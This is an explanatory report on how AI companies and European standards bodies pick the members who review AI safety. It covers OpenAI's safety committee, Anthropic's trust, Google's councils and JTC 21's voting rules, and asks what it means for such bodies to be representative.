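# Who Sits on AI Safety Review Boards and Standards Bodies, and Whom They Represent

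## What these bodies do and what makes one representative

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models of the day, which a handful of companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Australian Government, which announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for such companies, described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The Government has yet to say which models or companies that covers, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman.

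Two kinds of body judge whether AI models are safe enough. A safety review board works inside or alongside an AI company and reviews that company's models. A standards body writes technical rules that many companies follow. Each makes decisions for far more people than it has members, so critics of both ask who the members are and whom they represent.

### What a safety review board decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates three stages because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. During research, the company contains the model in a closed-off test environment. During internal deployment, its own staff use the model, and during external deployment, outsiders do. Depending on the stage, a review board may have to decide whether the company can continue training the model, let staff work with it, or release it.

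OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, sets two thresholds that determine when a model needs safeguards. A model reaches "High" when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" when it could open new ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, a model still in preparation, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and it paused internal work on Astra until stricter security controls were in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. OpenAI said at the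 same time that it wanted to change the framework, so these details may change.

The thresholds leave a good deal to judgement. Two well-informed people can read the same test results and disagree about whether safeguards minimise a risk "sufficiently", which is the main reason it matters who sits on the board.

Companies give that judgement to different people. A staff safety group consists of employees who advise executives. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that members of its Safety Advisory Group can recommend that the company deploy a model, test it further or strengthen its protections. The executives then approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee consists of company directors who oversee the executives but may depend on them for information. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that company leadership briefs the members of the Safety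 and Security Committee on safety evaluations. An outside trust gives some power over the company to people who do not work there. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for instance, can elect directors, which gives them only an indirect say over releases. Of these groups, the employees probably know the most about what the model can do, but they can only advise.

### What a standards body produces

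A standards body publishes agreed definitions, test methods, and lists of what a developer must do and record. These are drafted by committees whose members come from companies, public authorities, universities and consumer groups. The committees aim for consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity. Most standards are voluntary, so a firm can ignore one and accept the commercial consequences.

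In the European Union, some standards carry legal weight. EU product safety laws usually state general requirements, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks European standards bodies to work out the details in harmonised standards. Once the Commission has checked a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) notes that Article 40(1) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, grants this presumption. The Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023 from two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts them. Companies can in principle prove compliance another way, but the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions,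 wrote in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that in practice the standard can be the only way. For that reason, she added, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards "form part of EU law". JTC 21's members therefore help shape the law without having to be elected or hold public office.

This matters more because the committee's work isn't purely technical. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and to take "appropriate" steps against it. Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act in effect leaves the hard part, deciding what counts as bias and how much of it is tolerable, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Consider a system that sorts emergency calls, where real emergencies are more common among old callers than among young ones.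 Its designers might want it to miss the same share of emergencies in both groups, to raise false alarms at the same rate in both, and to make an alarm equally likely to be correct in both. It is mathematically impossible to meet all three goals unless the system never raises a false alarm. Someone has to choose which goal to give up, and engineering training doesn't particularly help with that choice. Davis and Schmidt argue that a standards body in this position can decide the matter itself, for which it arguably lacks legitimacy, or seek consensus among parties with opposed interests, which may be impossible. The Commission seems to have recognized part of the problem. In an updated draft of its request, issued in January 2025, it told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection.

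American companies are planning a body that would combine the two kinds. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. It would be modelled on the American organisation through which brokers and investment firms regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. Mackenzie Austin objects to the lack of oversight, arguing in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that the brokers' regulator works only because a government agency supervises it. The AI body would also coordinate testing before release, which is closer to a review board's work than to writing standards, and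 the companies whose models need testing would pay for it.

### Four meanings of "representative"

Calling one of these bodies unrepresentative can mean several things. Political theorists have distinguished these meanings more carefully than most writers on AI, usually starting from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists the four "views" of representation that Pitkin found in ordinary usage. Three apply well to these bodies: resemblance to the represented, action in their interest, and formal authority to act for them. The fourth, symbolic representation, depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them, so it applies less well to committees that most people have never heard of. This section replaces it with a different idea, that members should cover the range of expert opinion.

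A body has descriptive representation to the extent that its members resemble the people they stand for or share their experiences. Pitkin was wary of it because a person can resemble you without having any obligation to you, and she wrote that it left "no room for representation as accountability". The political theorist Anne Phillips answered that people from excluded groups bring up interests that everyone else has overlooked. Her argument fits AI committees fairly well, because much of their work consists of anticipating harms, and people tend to think of harms they have encountered. Iris Marion Young, another theorist, pointed out that groups also contain differences, so a member who stands for a group may represent only its dominant part.

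Members can also speak for the interests of affected people without resembling them. A trade-union official on a standards committee who has never worked in a warehouse may still argue the warehouse workers' case better than they would. Pitkin called this substantive representation, and it is judged by whether the outcome serves the people represented. That is hard to determine, because an interest can mean what people want or what is good for them, and theorists have not agreed on a measurable definition. It is also not always clear who authorized the speaker. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes informal representatives, who are neither elected nor appointed but speak for a group because an audience treats them as doing so. A consumer advocate may come to represent consumers simply because the rest of the committee turns to her whenever consumers come up.

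For a body of specialists, many people would ask instead whether the members cover the range of expert opinion. The closest argument in political theory is John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer's, about international organisations. These organisations affect too many people to include them all in a meeting, so Dryzek and Niemeyer propose that the meeting represent discourses, meaning ways of framing and judging a problem. An AI review board chosen this way would include both members who expect advanced models to escape human control and members who think criminal misuse is the larger danger. If one researcher in twenty holds a view, a board of five chosen to resemble researchers as a whole will usually leave it out, while a board meant to cover the arguments may need to include someone who holds it.

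In the remaining sense, members represent the people who authorised them and to whom they must answer. Pitkin noted that this alone sets no standard for how members behave. Answering to people can mean that they can remove the member, or only that the member must explain what was done and why. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks explanation may be enough when people have chosen a representative who already shares their aims, which makes the choice crucial. The public does not choose anyone on a company's board committee. On JTC 21, even explanation is hard to get, since the Commission told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the committee's minutes could not be released to the general public because of data protection and copyright.

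A body can be representative in one of these senses but not another. A legislature made up of lawyers may have full authority to act for the public even though its members don't resemble the population. A randomly chosen panel may resemble the population but not be accountable to it.

### Compared with whom?

All four meanings require a reference population, the group with which the membership is compared. Resemblance, interests and authority must each be tied to a particular group, and even the range of expert opinion depends on who counts as an expert. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021), a history of the idea, concludes that the word "representative" can rarely stand alone, and that using it without saying in what way and to what extent is misleading.

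A hypothetical board of five Americans might have three professors of machine learning, a retired intelligence officer and a corporate lawyer. It seems to represent AI researchers reasonably well, at least by occupation, though if the three professors agree with each other it may cover little of what researchers think. It doesn't resemble American citizens on nearly any trait one might check. Users are a different population again, since many live abroad and some are children. Workers whose jobs the model might take over have no one on the board who does such a job. A hospital or small software firm that must comply with the rules might value having a lawyer on the board, but no member would bear the costs of compliance.

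Austin measures AI governance against citizens' views, citing polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". These polls are decent evidence of how much risk Americans want to take for faster development. They are little evidence of whether a particular model's safeguard will hold, and no evidence of what people elsewhere who use the same models want. Most decisions to release a model involve both how much risk to accept and whether the tests measure what they should. A board should probably be measured against the people who would bear the harm on the first question, and against competent researchers on the second.

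Once the population is settled, someone must still choose which of its traits the body should match. No body can match them all. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a committee tries to design a congress for all humanity and finds that only the whole world would suffice. The choice of traits can also exclude people. For *Middletown*, their 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Helen and Robert Lynd wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose one with few Black and foreign-born residents, conceded that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left its Black residents out of their results. Readers still took the book as a portrait of America.

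### Independence and competence

A body can be representative without being independent or competent, and vice versa. A member is independent if they have no salary, shares or future contracts to lose by displeasing the company. A review board of five outside professors who own no stock and take no fee would be independent of the company. But if they all trained in the same department and regard misuse by criminals as the only serious danger, they will miss whatever their department taught them to ignore. Conflict-of-interest rules won't help, because none of the members has a conflict of interest.

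Choosing members for competence, the ability to do the task well, sometimes means choosing people because they are unlike everyone else. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local crops. The US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method and, as Chasalow and Levy recount, valued these volunteers because they could judge a harvest better than their neighbours could. By the 1920s the figures had proved unreliable, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and the department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms. Being exceptional then became a drawback, since an exceptional farmer's field is a poor guide to the average one. The department eventually turned to random sampling. An AI company that asks an expert whether a safeguard will hold is using her as the department used its early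 reporters. If it then asks her how much risk the public would accept, it is treating someone chosen for her expertise as a sample of the public.

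## How AI companies choose their safety reviewers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each picked the first members of the bodies that would review them. They used ordinary powers under company law, which let a board form a committee from its own directors, a chief executive appoint employees, and founders set up a trust and name its trustees. Outside influence was clearest at OpenAI, where two state attorneys general attached conditions to a restructuring in 2025, though those conditions built on a committee whose chair OpenAI had already chosen.

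### OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had left. Leike had accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products". Morris (2024) recounts in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman, the chief executive, announced he would lead the new committee only weeks after dismantling the company's earlier safety group. In August OpenAI (2024) listed five other directors on the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and a newcomer, Zico Kolter. The committee also included some of the company's technical experts. It could only make recommendations, and Altman helped make them while running the projects under review.

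Altman and Taylor left the committee in September 2024. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nakasone, a retired general; and Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. OpenAI gave the committee power to supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns, as Morris reported.

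OpenAI called the new arrangement independent, and it was in the sense that no executive sat on the committee. But all four members were OpenAI directors, and some had business ties to the industry. Quora runs Poe, an app that offers chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI. Kolter was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. Such ties are common among people who know enough about AI to do the job, and they don't show that anyone judged a model too leniently. But they mean that removing the chief executive resolved only the most obvious conflict of interest.

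The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so a person normally has to become a director before joining it. The board chooses its own new directors, a method called co-optation. Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. The Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so delaying a product can reduce the value of the Foundation's assets.

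The attorneys general of California and Delaware became involved because OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, describes the agreements that allowed the change. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, so he would have no vote on the company's commercial decisions. He would have "full observation rights" on the company's board and access to the information its directors received about AI safety decisions.

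California's memorandum names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. This gives Kolter some protection as the current chair, but it does little to settle what kind of person should succeed him. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he doubted the current leaders would do "anything crazy" soon. He worried about their successors, because a governance arrangement has to work for decades.

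It's also hard to tell how much the committee can do without management's cooperation. O'Brien wrote that it has authority to halt a release, but Kolter told him that the members could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". These descriptions are equivalent if the company must comply with such a request. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Having its own staff would matter a good deal because the members otherwise learn about a model mainly from the executives who want to release it.

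#### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in the same field. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. If nobody has left since 2025, the committee now has five members.

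Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation stated in a footnote to its announcement that in this role he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal limits his work for the government, not his work for OpenAI. It is fairly broad, since it also keeps him out of tests of rival companies' models, where an OpenAI director would have an interest in the result. CAISI can no longer use one of its best-known experts for the work he had been doing there.

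The recusal leaves some cases unresolved. CAISI guidance for every frontier company would affect OpenAI, but it is debatable whether that would make it an "OpenAI-related matter". A conflict could also arise at OpenAI, where Christiano may vote on a risk that he learned about in government. Federal ethics rules restrict what officials may do with confidential information, but the announcement mentions no OpenAI decision from which he would withdraw.

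Christiano's views probably widened the range of opinion on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Companies rarely appoint reviewers who publicly hold that opinion of them. The other members may share some of his concern, since he wrote that they were taking the problem seriously. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which seems sensible because outsiders cannot read the committee's proceedings.

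#### The staff group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, usually gives its advice before a decision reaches the directors. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had the company's leadership appoint the group's chair and members, so the people receiving the advice chose who gave it. This is normal for a staff committee, but the members also depend on the company for their salaries.

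That dependence became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, as the groups that oversee safety at the company. They argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside researchers. They acknowledged that other versions of the events were circulating, and they have a grievance against the company. But if even part of their account is right, better appointments to the staff group won't solve the problem, because its members rely on what other employees are willing to tell them.

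In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he accused the company of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. His memorandum relies on Kolter's committee, but he evidently doesn't think the committee is enough.

### Anthropic

Anthropic made its overseers more independent of the company. It is also a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the founders thought this insufficient because the legal form lets directors consider the public's interests without making them answer to the public. The founders therefore created a trust with places for five trustees. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust holds a special class of shares that have no economic value but let the trustees elect a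 proportion of the directors that was to grow over time.

Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees, according to a press account quoted in the online discussion *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. They looked for expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when the security expert Richard Fontaine joined. The trust agreement that sets the rules is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether this consultation is a courtesy or close to a veto. Trustees serve one-year terms, so each needs the others' support to stay on.

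#### The trustees in 2026

In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust, and two founding trustees left: Kanika Bahl, who runs the development charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined on 9 July. In August Cuéllar resigned to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, took one of the two empty places on 21 October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The four trustees were then Stubbs, Bernanke, Fontaine and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

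Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the conflict rules. Anthropic (2026) describes trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they own no shares in the company. But Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it within about seven months. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, and he may not have considered it until late. Still, a ban on shares does not address the conflict of interest that a possible job creates. A trustee who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and outsiders can't distinguish that trustee from one who simply agrees with them. To address this, many regulators impose a waiting period before an official may join a firm they supervised.

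The mix of expertise has also moved away from the founders' plan. Fontaine's expertise is in national security, and Shah has long experience of running a social enterprise. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, although Stubbs uses AI in his own research and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. From his reading of the company's stock-market filing, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows Anthropic closely, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That seems fair, though the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and judging people well may matter more for that than understanding neural networks.

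The trust once had a prominent safety researcher, Christiano, who was among its first five trustees and left in 2024 when he took his government post. He has now held a seat on oversight bodies at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and has worked for the government unit that tests both companies' models. If the people choosing reviewers want someone who is both expert in alignment and trusted by company leaders, they have few candidates.

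#### What the trust controls

The trust is entitled to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held each seat in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant.

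Because of that vacancy, the trust did not have a majority on the board in October, although it was entitled to choose most of the directors. It had elected three of the six sitting directors, and shareholders had elected the other three. Amodei, the chief executive, has the deciding vote in a tie, so his side would have won if the board had split along those lines. Nothing suggests that it did, and the trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat.

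Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public made its seven co-founders another centre of power. Its registration statement, the document that US companies file before such a sale, appeared on 26 October. It gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, so public investors cannot outvote them however many shares they buy. The co-founders vote through a separate company, in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

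Commentators disagree about how much power this leaves the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds a less direct power in the filing, because the trustees can elect and remove most of the directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. To stop a release, the trust would therefore have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with people who would. That could work against a policy the company pursued for months, but it would be too slow to stop a release planned for the following week.

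Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. loops found no such provision in the company's pre-filing charter, and guessed that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Both may be right, because companies often rewrite their charters just before selling shares. Either way, the trust's independence depends partly on terms its founders wrote.

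Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold seats that the trust fills. Executives chose the first trustees, trustees chose later trustees, and the trust chose the two directors, so the company had a say in the early appointments but no direct control over the last ones. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee.

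Most decisions about individual models never reach the trust. They fall under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. An early announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, required the board to approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the policy's requirements. Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. He owned about 242 million shares in September 2026, including some stock options, so the rule against owning shares doesn't extend to the person with the most direct say. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the division of duties may have changed since.

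### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google tried an outside council earlier than its rivals. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight members it had chosen itself. They included Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, were also members. The council was to meet four times that year to give advice, but it had no power to stop a product.

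More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James from the council, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

Google apparently wanted members with a range of political opinions, while the petitioners asked whether James would protect the people whom AI systems were most likely to harm. Both are reasonable tests of representation. Google had picked the members itself, without an agreed procedure, so every objection to a member was also an objection to Google's judgement. An open call for candidates, or a place filled by a civil-rights organisation, might not have prevented the quarrel, but it would have given Google a procedure to defend as well as its own choice.

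Google has since relied more on insiders. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council. Two senior managers, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google has named these leaders but has not published full lists of members or explained how it selects members.

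Meta, Microsoft and xAI each published a framework in 2025 that relied on managers rather than a separate review board. Meta's left decisions to senior leaders after a review by internal teams and, in some cases, outside experts. Microsoft's gave the final word on deployment to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. xAI planned to make specific employees responsible for specific risks. This makes it clearer who is accountable than a committee would, but no one in the chain can refuse approval without defying an employer. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may assign the work differently.

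The table sets the appointment rules side by side.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Term and removal | Limits on conflicts of interest | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, normally from its own directors | Not published | Chief executive left in 2024; Christiano's recusal covers only his government work | Can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns |
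| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, under the 2023 rules | Members are employees, whom the company can dismiss | Members work for the company | Nothing; it advises executives |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with the company | One year; removal rules not published | Trustees may not own Anthropic shares | Nothing directly; it elects and removes most directors |
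| Google DeepMind's councils | Not published; senior managers lead them | Not published | Not published | Review plans for handling dangerous capabilities |
| Meta, Microsoft and xAI | No separate board; managers or named employees decide | Same as for other staff | Decision-makers work for the company | Executives can hold back their own models |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: safeguards on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee is to oversee the safeguards, receive reports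 from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord could be a large change for Google, Meta and xAI, which would have to give directors a safety responsibility that their 2025 frameworks mostly gave to staff. The signatories were the heads of those three companies, Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign.

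Who qualifies depends on how "independent" is defined. Stock exchanges already have a test. Nasdaq, for example, does not count a director as independent if they have worked for the company within the past three years. By that standard Christiano, who left OpenAI's staff in 2021, could qualify, while Cuéllar could not sit on an Anthropic committee as an independent director. But the test is about ties to the company, so a director can pass it while owing the seat to one person. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, holds a majority of its shareholder votes. He can decide who joins the board, and the safety committee would have to come from that board.

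By November 2026 no signatory appeared to have named a committee specifically to meet the Accord. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they already had one. OpenAI's is part of the Foundation's board, but the Accord seems to refer to a company's own directors, so OpenAI's argument would depend on whether a parent charity's board counts. Anthropic's has only two members, although both came through the trust and neither is a company executive.

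The signatories have moved faster on outside auditors. ITPro reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, citing its commitments under the Accord. The four organisations get access to unreleased models, training data and internal monitoring systems, which could give the directors information that doesn't come from the executives. But OpenAI chose the four itself, and the Accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government. Trump says he is considering his own ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but when he announced the Accord he named no candidates and did not explain how the committee would work.

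## How standards bodies admit members and reach decisions

Experts need the approval of a national standards body to join JTC 21, the European committee that writes the AI Act's standards, and companies do not pick its members. Experts can debate the wording of a draft but cannot vote on it, because votes belong to countries.

### An expert's route into JTC 21

The people who work on AI standards include engineers at small non-profits who think the standards should require tougher risk tests. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* introduces Gealy as the standards lead at SaferAI, a French group that models AI risks. His background is in spacecraft testing.

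The engineer has to start with AFNOR, the French standards body, because JTC 21's members are the national bodies of 34 European countries and it doesn't admit individuals. An AFNOR committee follows the European work on AI and settles the French position on it. AFNOR charges many participants a fee, with exemptions for groups such as small firms and consumer associations, while its British counterpart, BSI, charges nothing. A non-profit that works on AI risk may or may not qualify for an exemption.

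AFNOR can then nominate her to one of JTC 21's working groups, where experts from different countries draft the text. Under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21's two parent organisations, she speaks there for herself and not for France. She can propose a clause that the French committee never discussed, and a German expert can support it even if his own national body would rather he didn't. The working group settles the text by discussion rather than by vote, so an expert who proposes good wording and defends it patiently can have a lot of influence at this stage.

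Once the draft leaves the working group, each country's delegation presents an agreed national position on it in JTC 21's plenary meetings. The engineer can attend only as part of the French delegation, and she can't argue for her clause there if the French committee has rejected it.

When JTC 21 thinks a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC send it to the national bodies for a public enquiry, which normally lasts twelve weeks. Anyone can comment through a national body without joining a committee. Each national body then submits its country's comments and a vote. In October 2025, a standard on quality management became the first one written for the AI Act to reach public enquiry.

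The comments go back to the working group in a table that lists, for each one, the clause, the objection, the commenter's preferred wording and the group's response. In the working group, the engineer can speak for herself again. The group has to consider every comment, but it doesn't have to satisfy the commenters.

The revised draft usually goes to a formal vote, in which the national bodies vote yes or no and can no longer request technical changes. CEN and CENELEC can skip this vote if the national bodies approved the draft at the enquiry. In October 2025, they made it easier for JTC 21, whose standards were late, to skip the formal vote, and gave some of the delayed drafts to small drafting groups.

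Recent editions of the CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations set two thresholds for approving a draft. At least 55% of the national bodies that vote must be in favour, and their countries must have at least 65% of the combined population of the countries voting. Abstentions don't count. The population threshold gives large countries considerable power to block drafts. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, so in a ballot of the 27 EU members those three could defeat a draft that the other 24 supported. They couldn't pass one by themselves, because approval would need at least 15 of the 27 votes.

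Companies have no vote of their own at any stage, though their employees may sit on the national committees that decide how a country votes. At ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, companies are members and can vote. In 2022 the EU amended its standardisation law so that only national standards bodies can take the main decisions on standards the Commission has requested.

#### Taking part without a vote

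Some organisations take part in JTC 21 outside any national delegation. ANEC represents European consumers and ETUC represents trade unions, and EU grants pay for some of this work. As liaison organisations, they receive drafts, send experts to working groups, propose wording and give opinions on a finished draft, but they can't vote.

Working groups don't vote on the text, so ANEC's lack of a vote matters there mainly when the group decides whose objections to take seriously. If the group ignores the German expert, Germany may vote no a year later, whereas ignoring ANEC carries no such risk. ANEC's best option is probably to persuade consumer organisations in several countries to press their own national bodies. This is slow, and each organisation needs someone who follows AI standards.

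### Who decides that there is consensus

Before countries vote on a draft standard, a committee has to reach consensus that it is ready for a vote. ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, define consensus partly by whether any "important part of the concerned interests" still opposes the draft on a substantial issue. The committee's leaders decide whether there is consensus, so they also judge which interests are important and which issues are substantial.

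Suppose the engineer and two academics object to a clause that lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, while forty experts from companies and consultancies accept it. Under the definition, the person running the meeting could reasonably say that three people don't amount to sustained opposition, but someone else could say that an important interest is still opposed, because those three are the only people present who speak for those at risk.

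ISO's directives require the leaders to try to resolve sustained opposition, but they don't give objectors a veto. If the attempt fails, the leaders can go ahead and the objectors can appeal. An appeal usually needs the support of a national body, so the engineer would have to persuade AFNOR that her clause was worth a formal dispute after failing to persuade the working group.

This is one reason why the chair of a committee, or the convenor who leads a working group, can have more influence than an ordinary member. They also set the agenda and decide when a discussion has gone on long enough. The national body that runs a committee's secretariat usually nominates its chair, which gives that body influence too. Danish Standards runs the secretariat for JTC 21.

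An editor has less formal authority but controls the text between meetings. The editor turns discussion into wording and often suggests a response to each comment. When the group has only a few hours to discuss several hundred comments, it will probably accept most of these suggestions unchanged. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a developer can ignore a "should" and still claim to have followed the standard. If a meeting agrees that developers "need to" compare error rates between age groups, the editor's choice between "shall" and "should" determines whether the comparison is required. Other members can object if they notice the change.

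Chairs and editors can't force a standard through, because it still has to pass a national vote. A convenor who declares consensus too early may only be postponing a defeat. But countries vote on the whole document, and few national bodies would reject eighty pages they mostly like because of one weak clause, so the working group's decision on that clause is often final.

### Other ways in

Other bodies give the decision to different people.

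| Body | Who can join | Who approves the final document |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies, which nominate experts | National bodies, by weighted vote |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, which nominate experts | National bodies, with one vote each |
| IEEE | Individuals, or organisations on some projects | Those who join the ballot |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and individuals | Working groups, under the consortium's board |
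| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop frontier models | Member companies |
| NIST's AI consortium | Organisations that sign a research agreement | NIST |

#### National delegations at SC 42

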